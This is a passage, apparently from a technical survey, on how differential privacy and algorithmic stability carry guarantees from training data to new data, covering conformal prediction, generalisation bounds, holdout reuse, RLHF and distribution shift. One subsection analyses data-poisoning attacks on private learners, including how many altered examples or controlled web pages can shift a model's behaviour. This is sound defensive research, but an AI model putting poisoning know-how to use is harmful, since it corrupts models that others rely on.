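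The memoriser from earlier sections is the extreme case. Suppose it gives probability 1 to the stored label of any photograph in its table, and probability 1/2 to each of the two labels for any other photograph. Its training scores are all 0, so the threshold is 0. Both labels score 1/2 on any new photograph, so every new prediction set is empty and the coverage is 0.

Cho and Awan (2026), in *Beyond Data Splitting*, measured the effect of reusing training data to set the threshold. They trained a classifier without privacy on BloodMNIST, a data set of blood-cell images in eight classes, and it was right on 93.3% of its training images and 86.6% of new ones. At α = 0.1, the training scores gave a threshold of 0.41 and a coverage of 0.833, while held-out examples gave a threshold of 0.83 and a coverage of 0.900. With the lower threshold, a label needed a probability of about 0.59 to enter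 the set, so no set had more than one label and about 7% were empty.

Full conformal prediction restores exchangeability by retraining. For each candidate label of a new input, it adds the input with that label to the training set, trains on all n + 1 examples, and keeps the label if its score is not too high compared with the others. The coverage is again at least 1 − α. For the 3,421 test images and eight classes in the BloodMNIST experiment, this would take 27,368 training runs, and under differential privacy every run would use part of the privacy budget. The jackknife+ takes less computation, training n models that each leave out one example, but it guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α.

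### Coverage for the training set in hand

These guarantees hold on average over training sets. Average coverage of 90% would allow a method to cover every new example for 90% of training sets and none for the other 10%.

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2025) quotes a result of Vovk that bounds the miscoverage rate of the split method. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the data, the rate is at most α + √(log(1/ρ)/(2m)), where m is the number of calibration examples. For m = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.139.

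For full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, no such bound holds without further assumptions. Bian and Barber constructed a learner and a distribution for which, with probability at least α − 6√(log n/n), the miscoverage rate is at least 1 − 1/n². With a million training examples and α = 0.1, the prediction sets miss practically every new example on nearly 8% of training sets. Bian and Barber also saw failures in ordinary linear regression when there were about as many features as examples, which makes the fitted model unstable.

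Liang and Barber prove that stability rules this out for both methods. They require the prediction on a new input to change little, on average, when m examples are added to the n training examples. Here m must be large, but it can be much smaller than n. Roughly, if the predictions hardly depend on a group of m examples, that group's scores resemble those of held-out examples, and only a large group determines the threshold accurately.

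This stability condition is weaker than differential privacy because it concerns randomly drawn examples rather than the worst case. It is also harder to verify. Liang and Barber cite a proof by Kim and Barber that no empirical test for certifying the stability of an arbitrary algorithm can have much more power than random guessing. A privacy guarantee instead follows from the design of the training algorithm. Private training also needs only one run, whereas full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ need many.

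### What privacy alone guarantees

Let S⁺ be the training set S with the new example added. If the model were trained on S⁺ and training ignored the order of the examples, all n + 1 scores would be exchangeable and the quantile rule would have coverage of at least 1 − α. In practice the correct label of the new example is unknown, so the model is trained on S. Privacy limits the effect of leaving out the new example, because S and S⁺ differ only by that example. Cho and Awan define neighbours this way, by adding or deleting one example rather than replacing one.

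The result uses a trade-off function f. An observer sees the model and guesses whether the training set was S or S⁺. If the observer wrongly guesses S with probability at most a when the training set was S⁺, then the observer wrongly guesses S⁺ with probability at least f(a) when it was S. Under perfect privacy, f(a) = 1 − a, and the observer can do no better than guess at random.

By the theorem, if coverage is at least 1 − α after training on S⁺, it is at least f(α) after training on S.

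1. Fix S and the new example. Let the observer guess S whenever the prediction set misses the correct label.
2. If the training set was S⁺, this guess is wrong with probability p, which is the miscoverage for this data.
3. If the training set was S, the observer is wrong exactly when the prediction set contains the correct label. By the definition of f, the probability of this is at least f(p).
4. Now average over data sets. The average of p is at most α. Since f is convex and never increases, the average of f(p) is at least f(α).

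For (ε,δ)-DP,

f(α) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)).

In the second entry, training on S instead of S⁺ multiplies the miscoverage by at most e^ε, and in the third it divides the coverage by at most e^ε, apart from δ, which is assumed negligible in the table. The last column gives the lower α needed to bring the guaranteed coverage back to 0.90.

| ε | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 | Level needed for 0.90 |
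|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.0905 |
| 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.0607 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.0368 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.0135 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |

Cho and Awan also prove that no better bound follows from f alone. In their example there are K possible inputs, each with a single correct label, and K is much larger than n. The learner counts how often each input-label pair occurs in the training set, adds noise to each of the K² counts, and publishes the noisy counts. The prediction set for an input contains the labels whose noisy count for that input is above a threshold.

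With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a threshold of −0.28 gives a coverage of 0.90 if the new pair is in the training set, because its true count is then 1. If it is not, its true count is almost always 0 and the coverage is 0.61, which equals f(0.1) for this noise. When n is large, the quantile rule would choose nearly the same threshold from the training examples, so conformal prediction calibrated on those examples can perform this badly with a private learner.

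Knowing the whole function f gives a much stronger coverage guarantee than knowing one pair (ε,δ). For μ-Gaussian DP, the unit used for DP-SGD earlier, f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For the small DP-SGD run used as an accounting example, f(0.1) is 0.81 when computed from its μ of 0.41 but only 0.50 when computed from its ε of 1.6. A run with VaultGemma's noise and sampling rate has a μ of about 0.05, which guarantees coverage of 0.89 at α = 0.1, while VaultGemma's published ε of 2 guarantees only 0.26.

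Unlike Liang and Barber's guarantee, this one is an average over data sets and training runs. The hybrid learner memorises S in one run out of fifty. Its guaranteed coverage is 0.88, but in the runs where it memorises S, every prediction set for a new photograph is empty.

### Keeping the threshold private

The threshold depends on the training scores, so releasing it exactly would reveal something about the data even if the model is private. Cho and Awan therefore find it with a noisy binary search. Each step counts the scores below the midpoint of the current interval, adds Gaussian noise, and keeps the lower half if the noisy count reaches the target rank and the upper half otherwise. After ten steps, the search returns the right end of the last interval. An earlier private method returned the midpoint, which is more likely to fall below the correct threshold.

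The method has two variants. The plain one searches for the usual rank r. The buffered one searches for a higher rank, to allow for the noise in the search and for the difference between training on S and on S⁺.

For the buffered variant, the guarantee applies the function f to training and calibration combined, which gives a coverage of 0.26 when the total ε is 2. This can be improved because S is fixed in the four-step proof, so the threshold depends only on the model and on extra noise that is independent of the data. An observer could generate that noise without learning anything, so only the privacy of the training step matters for coverage. The noise is still needed to protect the data. If training uses an ε of 1 out of the total of 2, the guaranteed coverage is 0.728.

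### Returning to 90% under stronger assumptions

Cho and Awan show that the coverage approaches 1 − α as n grows, using four assumptions in addition to the requirements that the examples are independent and that training ignores their order.

- Stable weights: adding one example moves the weights by more than a distance u with probability at most p.
- Smooth scores: moving the weights by a distance u changes any score by at most Lu.
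- No ties: under training on S⁺, no two scores are equal.
- No bunching: under training on S⁺, the probability that a score lies within a small distance h below any given rank's score is at most c·h.

The first two assumptions imply that each score changes by at most Lu when the new example is left out of training. The new example can then fall on the wrong side of the threshold only if its score was within 2Lu of it, and the last assumption limits the probability of this to 2cLu. For the plain variant, the coverage is at least

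(1 − b)·(1 − α − z/(n + 1) − 2cLu − p),

where z is the number of ranks that the noisy search may lose, except with probability b.

For DP-SGD they get u and p from coupled runs, as in the earlier bound for convex losses, but without assuming convexity. Let T be the sum of the step sizes, C the clipping threshold, and M a limit on how fast the gradients change. If the algorithm divides by the expected batch size, the average distance between the final weights is at most

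(C/(nM))·(e^(MT) − 1).

This expression falls as 1/n if T stays bounded as n grows. Markov's inequality turns the average into a bound that holds with high probability, with u and p both equal to the square root of the expression, so the coverage shortfall is of order 1/√n rather than 1/n. The buffered variant raises the rank by an amount of order √n and has coverage of at least 1 − α for all sufficiently large n.

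The noise cancels in coupled runs, so ε affects the result only through the threshold search. The refined theorem is therefore mainly about the stability of gradient descent, and private training helps only because DP-SGD clips the gradients.

Cho and Awan verify the assumption of stable weights for several other private methods with a strongly convex loss. They verify the two assumptions about ties and bunching for certain regression problems, including ridge regression with a sufficiently strong penalty. For neural networks, these conditions remain assumptions.

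### Blood cells and house prices

The experiments compare the two variants with a private version of the split method. The split method trains on half the data and calibrates on the other half, and it can use the full ε on each half because no example appears in both. The new method uses all the data for both steps, so it must divide ε between them. In the optimal error for private convex problems, halving the data multiplies the 1/√n term by about 1.4 and the 1/(nε) term by 2, while dividing ε equally multiplies only the 1/(nε) term, by about 1.4. Reusing the data should therefore give a better model.

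On BloodMNIST, Cho and Awan trained a small network on features from a frozen image model, using 13,671 images per run. They repeated the experiment over 30 random training-test splits, with α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Plain: coverage | Plain: labels per set | Buffered: coverage | Buffered: labels per set | Split: coverage | Split: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.934 | 4.20 | 0.963 | 5.70 | 0.896 | 2.62 |
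| 1 | 0.898 | 1.77 | 0.904 | 1.82 | 0.901 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.70 | 0.904 | 1.73 | 0.901 | 1.72 |

At ε = 2 the coverage is close to 0.90 for all three methods, although privacy alone guarantees far less. The plain variant has the smallest sets at ε = 1 and ε = 2, but they are only 2.4% and 0.9% smaller than those from splitting. The buffered variant has slightly larger sets than splitting at both levels. Privacy increases set size much more than the choice of method does, since non-private splitting gives only 1.15 labels per set.

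At ε = 0.5 both variants produce clearly larger prediction sets than splitting. Training then has an ε of only 0.25, and the model is so unsure that the highest tenth of the scores lies very close to 1. The search's ten halvings cannot separate such scores from 1. It returned exactly 1 in 9 of the 30 plain runs and 17 of the 30 buffered ones, so the prediction sets in those runs contained all eight classes. Giving training 70% of the budget instead of half reduces the plain variant to 2.00 labels per set, compared with 2.62 for splitting. But Cho and Awan had fixed the equal division before the final experiments, and a user who tried several divisions on private data would also use up privacy budget doing so.

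The results were better on California Housing, a regression task with 20,640 observations. At the three values of ε, the plain variant's intervals were 5.7%, 6.9% and 6.9% narrower than those from splitting, and their coverage was 0.901 each time. Non-private reuse without a correction had a coverage of 0.860.

The refined theorem does not explain why the coverage was so good on BloodMNIST. The network has ReLU activations, whose gradients can jump, so no finite M exists. Even if one did, 1,500 steps of size 0.1 give T = 150, and for M = 1 the stability bound contains the factor e^150. For any M, the theorem requires a buffer of at least about 1,430 ranks, but only 1,366 training scores lie above the target rank. The experiments used a buffer of 10, plus the correction for noise in the search.

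A simpler explanation is that the private models overfitted less. The plain variant does not correct for reusing the training data, so its threshold would have been too low if the private training scores had been much smaller than those of new images. At ε = 2 the private model classified 74% of new images correctly, against 87% for the non-private one, so it probably had less room to fit individual examples. The experiments do not show how much of any reduction in overfitting is due to the noise, because the non-private models were also trained with a different optimiser and without clipping.

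### Lowering the quantile level instead

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, use the same inequality in the opposite direction. Instead of keeping the level at α and accepting a lower coverage, they lower the level to

α′ = e^(−ε)·(α − δ)

and take the correspondingly higher threshold from the training scores. These are the levels in the last column of the first table. If the threshold is released exactly, they prove a coverage of at least 1 − α − e^ε/(n + 1), without any assumption about the weights or the distribution of the scores. The last term is unnecessary. Applying the four-step argument above to the exact threshold, with S fixed, gives 1 − α.

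The guarantee requires larger prediction sets. If training on S and S⁺ gives almost the same model, the actual coverage is about 1 − α′. When the user requests 0.90, this is 0.963 at ε = 1 and 0.986 at ε = 2. At ε = 8 and n = 10,000, the required rank exceeds n, so every prediction set must contain every label. When ε is large, lowering the level therefore keeps the guarantee valid but makes the sets barely informative, whereas keeping it at α gives small sets with a worthless guarantee.

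This version protects only the model, so Wu and colleagues also propose one that makes the threshold private. The second version splits ε into ε₁ for training and ε₂ for calibration, lowers the level by a further 2/(nε₂), and chooses the threshold with the exponential mechanism. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.05, the level falls from 0.095 to 0.055.

The proof that this version has coverage 1 − α requires two additional assumptions. The first is that the randomly chosen threshold is not too low on average. The second is that, for every candidate threshold and nearly every data set, the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold is at most e^(ε₁) times roughly the share of training scores that exceed it, plus δ.

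Sampling error alone can violate the second assumption. If the model is fixed in advance and 10% of new scores exceed the threshold, then with ε₁ = 0.05 the assumption requires at least 9.5% of the training scores to exceed it. With 1,000 examples, this fails on about 30% of data sets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they need conditions that are easier to verify. They also give a coverage guarantee for a fixed trained model, but it assumes that training scores and new scores have the same distribution given that model, and overfitting makes the two distributions differ.

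In the experiments, mostly at ε = 0.1, the intervals were shorter than those of a private split method with coverage near the target. But the comparison favours reuse, because the split method used only ε/2 on each half of the data, although separate halves can each use the full ε.

Combining the two papers gives a fully private guarantee without the extra assumptions. One lowers the miscoverage level according to the ε of the training step, as Wu and colleagues do, and finds the threshold with Cho and Awan's noisy search, corrected for its noise. With ε = 1 for training and 90% coverage as the target, the search has to aim slightly above the 96.3% quantile of the training scores, compared with slightly above the 90% quantile for held-out examples.

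## What else can a stability bound certify about a trained model?

The coverage guarantee for private training is one instance of a more general four-step argument for extending many kinds of properties from training data to new data.

1. The training method is stable, with a constant that shrinks like 1/√n or faster. Authors usually cite Gibbs posteriors, SGLD or differentially private learners here.
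2. Stability limits the expected gap between training data and new data for every loss between 0 and 1.
3. The property of interest, such as accuracy on a subgroup, is an average of such a loss.
4. The property therefore holds on new data almost as well as on the training data.

The logic is sound, but it relies on five premises. The stability theorem must cover the algorithm that actually ran, and the loss must be bounded. New data must come from the same distribution as the training data, and n must count independent units. The constant in front of the rate must also be small.

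### A 1/n rate with an enormous constant

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α*, study a family of measures of how strongly a model depends on its training data. For α = 1 the measure is twice a TV distance, and for α = 2 it depends on the variance of the model's probability density across data sets. To bound the α = 2 measure, they define adaptive density stability. A learner has this property with constant g if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every model w,

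|P_S(w) − P_S′(w)| ≤ g·P_W(w),

where P_W is the density of the model averaged over data sets. The generalisation bound follows in three steps.

1. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of a function of n independent examples is at most half the sum of its mean squared changes when one example is replaced. The variance of P_S(w) over data sets is therefore at most n·g²·P_W(w)²/2.
2. The expected gap is the sum over models of the covariance between P_S(w) and minus the training error of w. Each covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and for a loss in [0,1] the training error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n).
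3. Summing over models, the factors √n cancel, and the expected gap is at most g/(2√2).

For a Gibbs posterior with a loss in [0,1], Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues use two limits familiar from its privacy proof: one replacement changes the density by a factor of at most e^(2β/n), and n replacements by at most e^(2β). This gives

g = e^(2β)·(e^(2β/n) − 1),

which falls as 1/n if β stays fixed. The first step of the general argument seems to hold with room to spare. The table compares the resulting bound with the simpler limit β/(2n) for n = 10,000.

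| β | Bound from density stability | β/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.00025 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁸⁴ | 0.005 |

The new bound is vacuous for β above about 4. A β that small barely favours low training error. The best compromise between fit and stability usually needs β of order √n, which is 100 here. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's constant grows rapidly with β and that the rate holds only at a fixed β.

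The condition itself is too strict, so a sharper proof would not help. Suppose a coin lands tails 90% of the time, and the learner draws "always heads" or "always tails" from a Gibbs posterior with n = 10,000 and β = 100. On a data set with equally many heads and tails, each model has probability 1/2, and turning one head into a tail changes both probabilities by 0.005. But averaged over data sets generated by this coin, "always heads" has a probability of about e^(−80), so g must be at least 0.005·e^80, which exceeds 10³². The condition fails because of data sets that would practically never occur, even though this learner almost always returns "always tails" and has an expected gap of practically zero.

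Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues state that their calculation applies to exact draws from the Gibbs posterior and does not establish density stability for SGLD after finitely many steps. Their bound limits the average generalisation gap but does not limit the gap of an individual model.

The experiments used other versions of the bound, which measure how much the losses reveal about which example of each pair was in the training set. On MNIST, with 150 networks trained for each sample size, several of the estimates came close to the measured gap. But the estimates require a second set of examples held out of training, which could also be used to measure the gap directly. The paper presents the comparisons as descriptive, not as certificates.

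### The algorithm, the loss and the unit

A theorem can fail to match the algorithm after the main training run as well as during it. Suppose a developer trains 20 private models with different learning rates on the same data and keeps the one with the lowest training error. The guarantee of ε for each run does not apply to the whole search. Adding the 20 guarantees gives 20ε for the search. If a privately pretrained model is fine-tuned on other data with ordinary, non-private training, the guarantee still covers the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data.

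When the loss is unbounded, rare examples with huge losses can dominate the true error and be absent from the training set. For α above 2, Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues can relax the assumption of a bounded loss. Their bound then allows losses with infinite variance, but its explicit rate is n^(−1/α). For α = 3 the rate is n^(−1/3), provided the dependence measure does not grow with n, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

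A stability bound can change by orders of magnitude depending on which unit of data is treated as independent. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000,000 messages by sampling from a Gibbs posterior with β = 1,000 and a loss in [0,1]. If the messages are independent, the expected generalisation gap is at most β/(2n) = 0.0005. But if 1,000 users wrote 1,000 messages each, and each user has a distinctive style, only the users are independent. Deriving the bound then means swapping a whole user's messages, which can change the training error by 1/1,000, so the limit for messages from a new user is 1,000/(2 × 1,000) = 0.5. The same problem arises when n is the number of tokens in a language model's training data, because neighbouring tokens in a document depend on one another.

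### Subgroups, calibration and robustness

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, use the general argument to design algorithms. If every bounded property carries over from training data to new data, a developer can fix an unwanted behaviour on the training data and expect it to stay fixed. Their condition, distributional generalisation, is the same as Alabdulmohsin's uniform generalisation, so TV stability and differential privacy both imply it. The property may depend on the model as well as the example, so it can be the loss on an image with added noise, or on an adversarial example, which is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to fool this particular model.

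Kulynych and colleagues show that TV stability also limits the expected generalisation gap within a subgroup to τ, however small the group is. The swap argument still works inside a group, because exchanging one member in the training set for a fresh one produces a neighbour. The limit holds on data sets that contain the group. A limit of τ on the average gap alone would allow a gap of τ/q in a group that makes up a share q of the data. CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces, has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. With τ = 0.005, the limit on the average would allow this group a gap of 0.59, whereas TV stability limits its expected gap to 0.005. The accuracy measured in one run still has sampling error, which for 1,387 images can have a standard deviation of up to 0.013.

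Calibration is harder to carry over from training data to new data. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80%. Calibration error adds up absolute differences over bins of predicted probability, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel and a bound on the average gap is not enough. Kulynych and colleagues therefore bound the average absolute gap, which is at most 4τ for a TV-stable learner if n is at least 2/τ². They prove that the expected calibration errors on training data and on new data then differ by at most 4τ divided by the bin width.

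With ten bins and τ = 0.005, this limit is 0.2, far larger than the calibration errors people usually care about. Lowering it to 0.01 requires τ = 0.00025 and, by this theorem, at least 32 million examples. The paper does not test calibration experimentally.

Their experiments concern the group on which a classifier does worst. On CelebA, ordinary SGD had a large gap between training and test accuracy for blond men, and sampling this group more often during training hardly helped. With DP-SGD the gap was small, and the extra sampling improved test accuracy as intended. The gap grew as ε increased.

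The extra sampling also weakens privacy, because the guarantee depends on the highest sampling rate of any example. Balancing CelebA's four groups requires sampling blond men at 29 times the average rate. At ε between 2 and 12, balanced sampling lowered overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with DP-SGD but narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first two methods use weight penalties. The last one adds Gaussian noise to the gradients but does not clip them, so it has no privacy guarantee.

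| Data set | SGD | Balanced sampling | Balanced, private | Balanced, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 73.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 86.3 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 41.8 | 70.6 | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 57.4 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 |

Private training with balanced sampling beat ordinary balanced sampling on three of the five data sets. It did much worse on iNaturalist, probably because very small groups force a high sampling rate there. The results do not show that training data can replace held-out data, since Kulynych and colleagues used a validation set to choose every method's settings and stopping time. The theory also explains little of the success, since the generic limit on the gap is already 0.76 at ε = 2.

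Gradient noise also reduced overfitting in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples was about 30 percentage points higher for training images than for test images, and noise cut this gap to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also raised test accuracy on adversarial examples to about the level that early stopping achieves, but more noise lowered it again.

### Using a test set more than once

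A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error only if the model does not depend on that set. Developers often break this condition by testing many models on the same set and using the scores to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the scoring procedure private instead of the training. Earlier notions of stability do not suit this purpose because several stable steps, each chosen using the results of earlier ones, can form an unstable procedure. Differential privacy does, because the privacy losses of the steps add up in a predictable way.

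Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has access to the training set and the test set. The developer sees only its answers about the test set.

1. The developer submits a function with values in [0,1], such as the 0-1 loss of a new model.
2. Thresholdout compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the test set, and adds noise to the comparison.
3. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
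4. Otherwise it returns the test average plus noise and reduces a budget B by one. It stops answering when the budget is spent.

Only answers of the last kind use up privacy. The test averages therefore stay close to the true ones, by the same link between privacy and generalisation as in the transfer theorem. For m questions, an accuracy of a and a failure probability ρ, it is enough to have a test set of order

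(ln(m/ρ)/a²) · min(B, √(B·ln(ln(m/ρ)/a))).

The number of questions enters only through a logarithm, and a scales as 1/√n, just as it does for questions fixed in advance.

The explicit version of the theorem has large constants. For m = 1,000, B = 10, a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, it requires about 17 million test examples, whereas 530 are enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Using a fresh set of 530 examples for every question would take 530,000 in total. With the constants in this proof, Thresholdout needs less data than fresh sets only when m exceeds about 3,000 times B. Later versions of the transfer theorem have better constants.

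The budget is also a problem for neural networks. If a network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.1, the gap exceeds the threshold (0.075 here), so every such network uses one unit of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from the training set. It could come from a second held-out set, and the budget would then shrink only when the estimates from the two held-out sets differ by more than the threshold.

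A second algorithm, SparseValidate, needs no noise and answers any yes-or-no question about the test set. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. If the developer asks 100 questions and the algorithm stops after two answers of "yes", there are at most 5,051 such sequences. If a false "yes" has probability at most one in a million for any question fixed in advance, it has probability at most about 0.5% for a question chosen in response to earlier answers.

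### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training set to make the trained model misbehave. Poisoned examples do not come from the distribution D, so conditions that average over data sets, such as bounded mutual information, offer no protection. Differential privacy does, because it holds for every pair of neighbouring data sets. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who knows the training set and the algorithm but not the random noise, and who can change, add or delete at most k examples. The attacker tries to minimise the expected value of a cost C(w), which is low when the model w behaves as the attacker wants.

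If C is never negative, Ma and colleagues prove for an ε-DP learner that

expected cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost before it.

The proof applies the threshold argument used to derive uniform stability from DP, once for each of the k altered examples. If the attacker wants to raise a loss instead, its expected value can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε).

Suppose a classifier trained with ε = 0.1 mislabels a particular road sign in 5% of training runs. An attacker who changes 10 training examples can raise this rate to at most 14%, with 20 examples to at most 37%, and with 30 to at most 95%. At ε = 8, a common level for language models, changing a single example makes the guarantee vacuous.

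For (ε,δ)-DP the result is weaker and requires a bounded cost. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a cost between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.95, the lower bound reaches zero at 93 poisoned examples, whereas under pure DP it never does. The unit of privacy also matters, because if the guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, an attacker who controls one long web page controls several units.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two private learners, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the final weights. They used gradient descent to search for the most harmful examples. The attacks succeeded when they could poison enough examples, but did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. Private training may protect better than the theorem guarantees, or a better attack may exist.

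### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models to match human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. A KL divergence penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model. Here, n is usually the number of prompts.

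Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to the last stage. They assume that the true reward is known and is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and the answer. They also assume feature coverage, which means that the training prompts cover nearly all directions in which features can vary, and that the uncovered part shrinks as 1/n. For a model that maximises the objective on the training prompts, γ is then at most

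Γ/n + 2RC·√(Γ/n),

where C limits the length of the feature vectors, R limits the length of the parameter vector, and Γ depends on how evenly the prompts cover the features. The gap to the best possible model is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, whatever the number of features.

Γ can be very large because it contains 8RC³ times the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, divided by the square of the smallest positive eigenvalue. With R = 3, C = 1 and eigenvalues ranging from 0.01 to 0.1, Γ is at least 24,000. At n = 10,000 the limit on γ is then about 12, although the objective never exceeds 9 in absolute value. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 87 million prompts.

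The known reward also removes the main source of overfitting, which is noise in the rewards. The true reward parameters then maximise the objective on every set of prompts, and errors can arise only in directions that the prompts don't cover. The result therefore doesn't apply to a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly.

For gradient ascent with T steps and n prompts, Li and colleagues obtain an error of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), and for its stochastic version T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2). Keeping the 1/√n rate therefore takes about n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for the stochastic version, or 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps with 10,000 prompts. Their experiments are simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions. They warn that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply the guarantees in safety-critical settings without accounting for a wrong reward model.

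*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) drops the assumption that the reward is known and linear. It bounds the difference between a model's score in training and its score under the true reward by a sum of three terms.

- The sampling error comes from using finitely many prompts and answers, and it shrinks as 1/√n.
- The reward shift error is the root mean squared error of the reward model on its own training data, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the language model's answers follow the same distribution as the reward model's training data, and grows as they move apart.
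- The clipping error arises because developers cap extreme values in the KL penalty, so that training optimises a slightly different objective.

More prompts reduce only the sampling error. Suppose one type of answer makes up 1% of the reward model's training data. The reward model gives these answers a reward of 1 instead of 0 and is right about everything else, so its mean squared error is 0.01. Training then pushes the language model towards the overrated answers until they make up half of its output. The coverage coefficient is about 5, and the reward shift term is 5 × √0.01 = 0.5. This is also the actual overestimate, since half of the answers are overrated by 1. With 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt and typical settings for the penalty, the sampling term is about 0.04. A hundred times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.004 but leave the error of 0.5 unchanged.

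The basic theorem holds for a language model fixed before the prompts are drawn. Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound to extend it to models chosen using those prompts. For stochastic gradient descent, they approximate the end of training by a diffusion around a single minimum, so this version describes an idealised algorithm rather than the one actually run.

### When the inputs change

In RLHF, training itself changes the distribution of answers. More often, the inputs change after training, and stability does not protect against that.

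Suppose a classifier must distinguish cows from camels, which appear in equal numbers. In the training distribution, 99% of cows stand on grass and 99% of camels on sand. A Gibbs draw with n = 10,000 and β = 200 selects one of two models with equal prior probabilities. One uses the animal's shape and is wrong on 5% of photographs. The other uses only the background and is wrong on 1%. The draw returns the background model with probability about 0.9997. Its expected generalisation gap is at most β/(2n) = 0.01, and its error on new photographs from the same distribution is about 1%, in line with its training error.

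If a zoo that keeps all its animals on sand uses the classifier, the background model labels every animal a camel and has an error of 50%. The learner is as stable as before, but the swap argument fails because the zoo photographs and the training photographs come from different distributions. Neither more data nor stronger privacy would change the result.

A bound for the zoo needs an additional term. A fixed model's error under a new distribution exceeds its error under the old one by at most the TV distance between the two distributions. Here that distance is 0.5, so the bound is 0.51, close to the actual error. The added term does not depend on n, and estimating it requires some knowledge of the zoo's photographs.

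A developer could have detected this failure from the training data. About 50 of the 10,000 photographs show cows on sand, and the background model is wrong on all of them. By the subgroup result of Kulynych and colleagues, an error measured on that group carries over to new cows on sand. The developer could have used that error to predict the zoo's, but only by labelling the backgrounds and knowing that this group would matter. If the training set had contained no cows on sand, the developer could not have detected the failure from it.
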